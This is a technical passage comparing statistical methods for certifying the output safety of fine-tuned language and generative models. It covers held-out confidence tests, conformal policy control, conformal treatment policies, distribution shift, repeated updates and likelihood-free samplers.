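A developer can also train the model first and then decide whether to release it. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues proposed a general framework for this, called Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only if a statistical test supports its safety. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply it to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. Fine-tuning then maximises helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on average predicted harm. The method then uses a separate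 set of prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on that average. If the bound is low enough, the method returns the fine-tuned model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

The method can release an unsafe model only if the confidence limit falls below the true average cost. This happens with probability at most delta because the test data are not used in training.

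Chittepu and colleagues set the limit in their experiments with Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution. They note that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test when costs are bounded. The t-test is a poor choice for rare pass-or-fail events. If no failures appear, the sample's standard deviation is zero, and the t-test puts the upper limit at zero however small the sample is. The exact binomial bound is the right choice for such events.

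Limiting the average cost also differs from limiting the rate of harmful answers. If 99% of answers have a cost of -1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is -0.49, which passes a limit of zero. The zero point is somewhat arbitrary, because the cost model learns only from comparisons between answers, and adding the same number to every cost would not change how well the model fits those comparisons.

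In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and delta = 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. With 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate below 9.5%, just within the 10% target. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe model. In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and only one trial per limit, the method met all five cost limits, while an earlier method without the test missed the two strictest.

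The table compares how many clean samples each approach needs to certify a pass-or-fail failure rate of 1%.

| Approach | Clean samples | Source of samples | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control for a filter | 99 | The filtered model | Average over calibration samples |
| Conformal policy control, cap of 8 | About 800 | Base model | Average, plus the epsilon term |
| Binomial limit on the base model, times a cap of 8 | About 2,400 | Base model | 95% confidence |
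| Held-out test | 299 | Fine-tuned model | 95% confidence |

The held-out test needs few samples for a strong guarantee, but someone must first generate and label outputs from the untested model. This is usually acceptable for text that only testers see, but less so when checking an output means trying it in the world, for example by giving a drug dose. Conformal policy control needs labels only for outputs of the base model, and it can make usable a model that would fail the held-out test.

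An operator can also combine the two methods by choosing b with conformal calibration and then testing the clipped model on 299 fresh prompts. If no output fails, the binomial limit holds with 95% confidence, regardless of epsilon or any approximation in the weights.

### Deciding who receives a treatment

Conformal policy learning has a similar name but solves a different problem. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method for deciding which people should receive a treatment, while limiting the probability that a new person receives it and ends up worse off than without it. One application in the paper is an AI-based intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An operator could use the same approach to decide which users should get a new model in place of the old one.

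In its simplest form, the method uses a randomised experiment and a prediction of how well each person would do with the treatment. To decide whether to treat a new person, it counts the treated people in the experiment who had a bad outcome despite a prediction at least as good as the new person's, adds one, and divides by the number of treated people plus one. The new person receives the treatment if the result is at most alpha. With 999 treated people and alpha = 5%, the count can be at most 49.

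Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the method counts every bad outcome among treated people as possible harm. The full version also uses the untreated group wherever that gives a tighter limit. In randomised experiments, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any prediction model, but for observational data it holds only approximately, in large samples.

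The limit applies to the probability that a person is both treated and harmed, not to the probability of harm among those treated. If the rule treats 5% of people, alpha = 5% would allow all of them to be harmed. The method also gives no limit on the distribution of a generative model's outputs.

### When the prompts change

All these guarantees assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the distribution changes arbitrarily, the expected loss of their method rises by at most L_max times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration case and the new case. With 800 calibration cases and a distance of 0.001 each, the bound allows a rise of up to 80 percentage points.

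A much smaller correction is enough when the calibration cases share one distribution and the new case is independent of them. Once the operator has fixed the filter or the clipped model, changing the prompt distribution can change the average loss by at most L_max times a single total variation distance. In the same example, the limit rises from 1% to 1.1%.

An operator who knows how the prompts have changed can correct for it by reweighting the calibration cases. Suppose Spanish prompts rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, while the mix of prompts within each language stays the same. Each Spanish calibration case gets a weight of 3, and every other case gets 0.78. In policy control, these weights multiply the output weights, so a maximum weight of 8 becomes 24 and the required number of clean samples triples to about 2,400. If the change is unknown, the operator can estimate the weights from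 unlabelled prompts, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.

Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes with conformal martingales, which are running statistics that grow when new data stop resembling the calibration data. After an alarm, the operator should recalibrate on recent prompts. The guarantee is still an average over prompts, so it does not protect against a user who keeps sending one bad prompt.

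### Repeated updates

A developer who fine-tunes repeatedly can apply conformal policy control after each update. Data from earlier clipped models help because those models' outputs resemble the new model's more closely than the base model's do. Suppose the developer wants to recertify a clipped model with a cap of 8, using calibration data drawn half from that model and half from the base model. Under the mixture approximation, an output that the clipped model produces eight times as often as the base now has a weight of 8/(0.5 + 0.5 × 8) = 1.78. By the same calculation as before, about 180 clean points are then enough for a 1% target.

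The paper lets the developer clip against either the original safe model or the previous clipped model. Clipping against the previous model allows more change, but the caps multiply, so four updates with a cap of 8 each give a combined cap of 4,096. Each round's guarantee then depends on its new calibration data rather than on closeness to a model with a long record.

If the rounds produce equally many outputs and each has an expected failure rate of at most 1%, the whole series also has an expected failure rate of at most 1%. But a single round's actual failure rate can be much higher, because the guarantee applies only to the average. A held-out test limits the chance of such a round, provided the developer uses fresh test data for each update and splits the allowed error probability among the updates.

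### Models without likelihoods

Clipping requires the likelihood ratio between the two models, which diffusion and flow models do not readily provide. Prinster and colleagues mention estimating the ratio with a separate model, but point out that errors in the estimate invalidate the guarantee.

For a stochastic sampler, an operator can clip whole sampling paths instead of images, because the likelihood ratio of a path is easy to compute step by step. The operator records the base model's paths during calibration, labels the final images, and accepts or rejects complete paths at generation. The theorem then applies with paths as the outputs. Clipping paths never retains more probability than clipping images at the same b, and may retain much less, because two models can take different paths to the same image.

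A deterministic sampler has no usable path ratio. If the operator changes only the distribution of its starting noise and can compute the old and new noise densities, the same method works on the noise. Otherwise, a held-out test is the simpler choice, since it needs no likelihoods.
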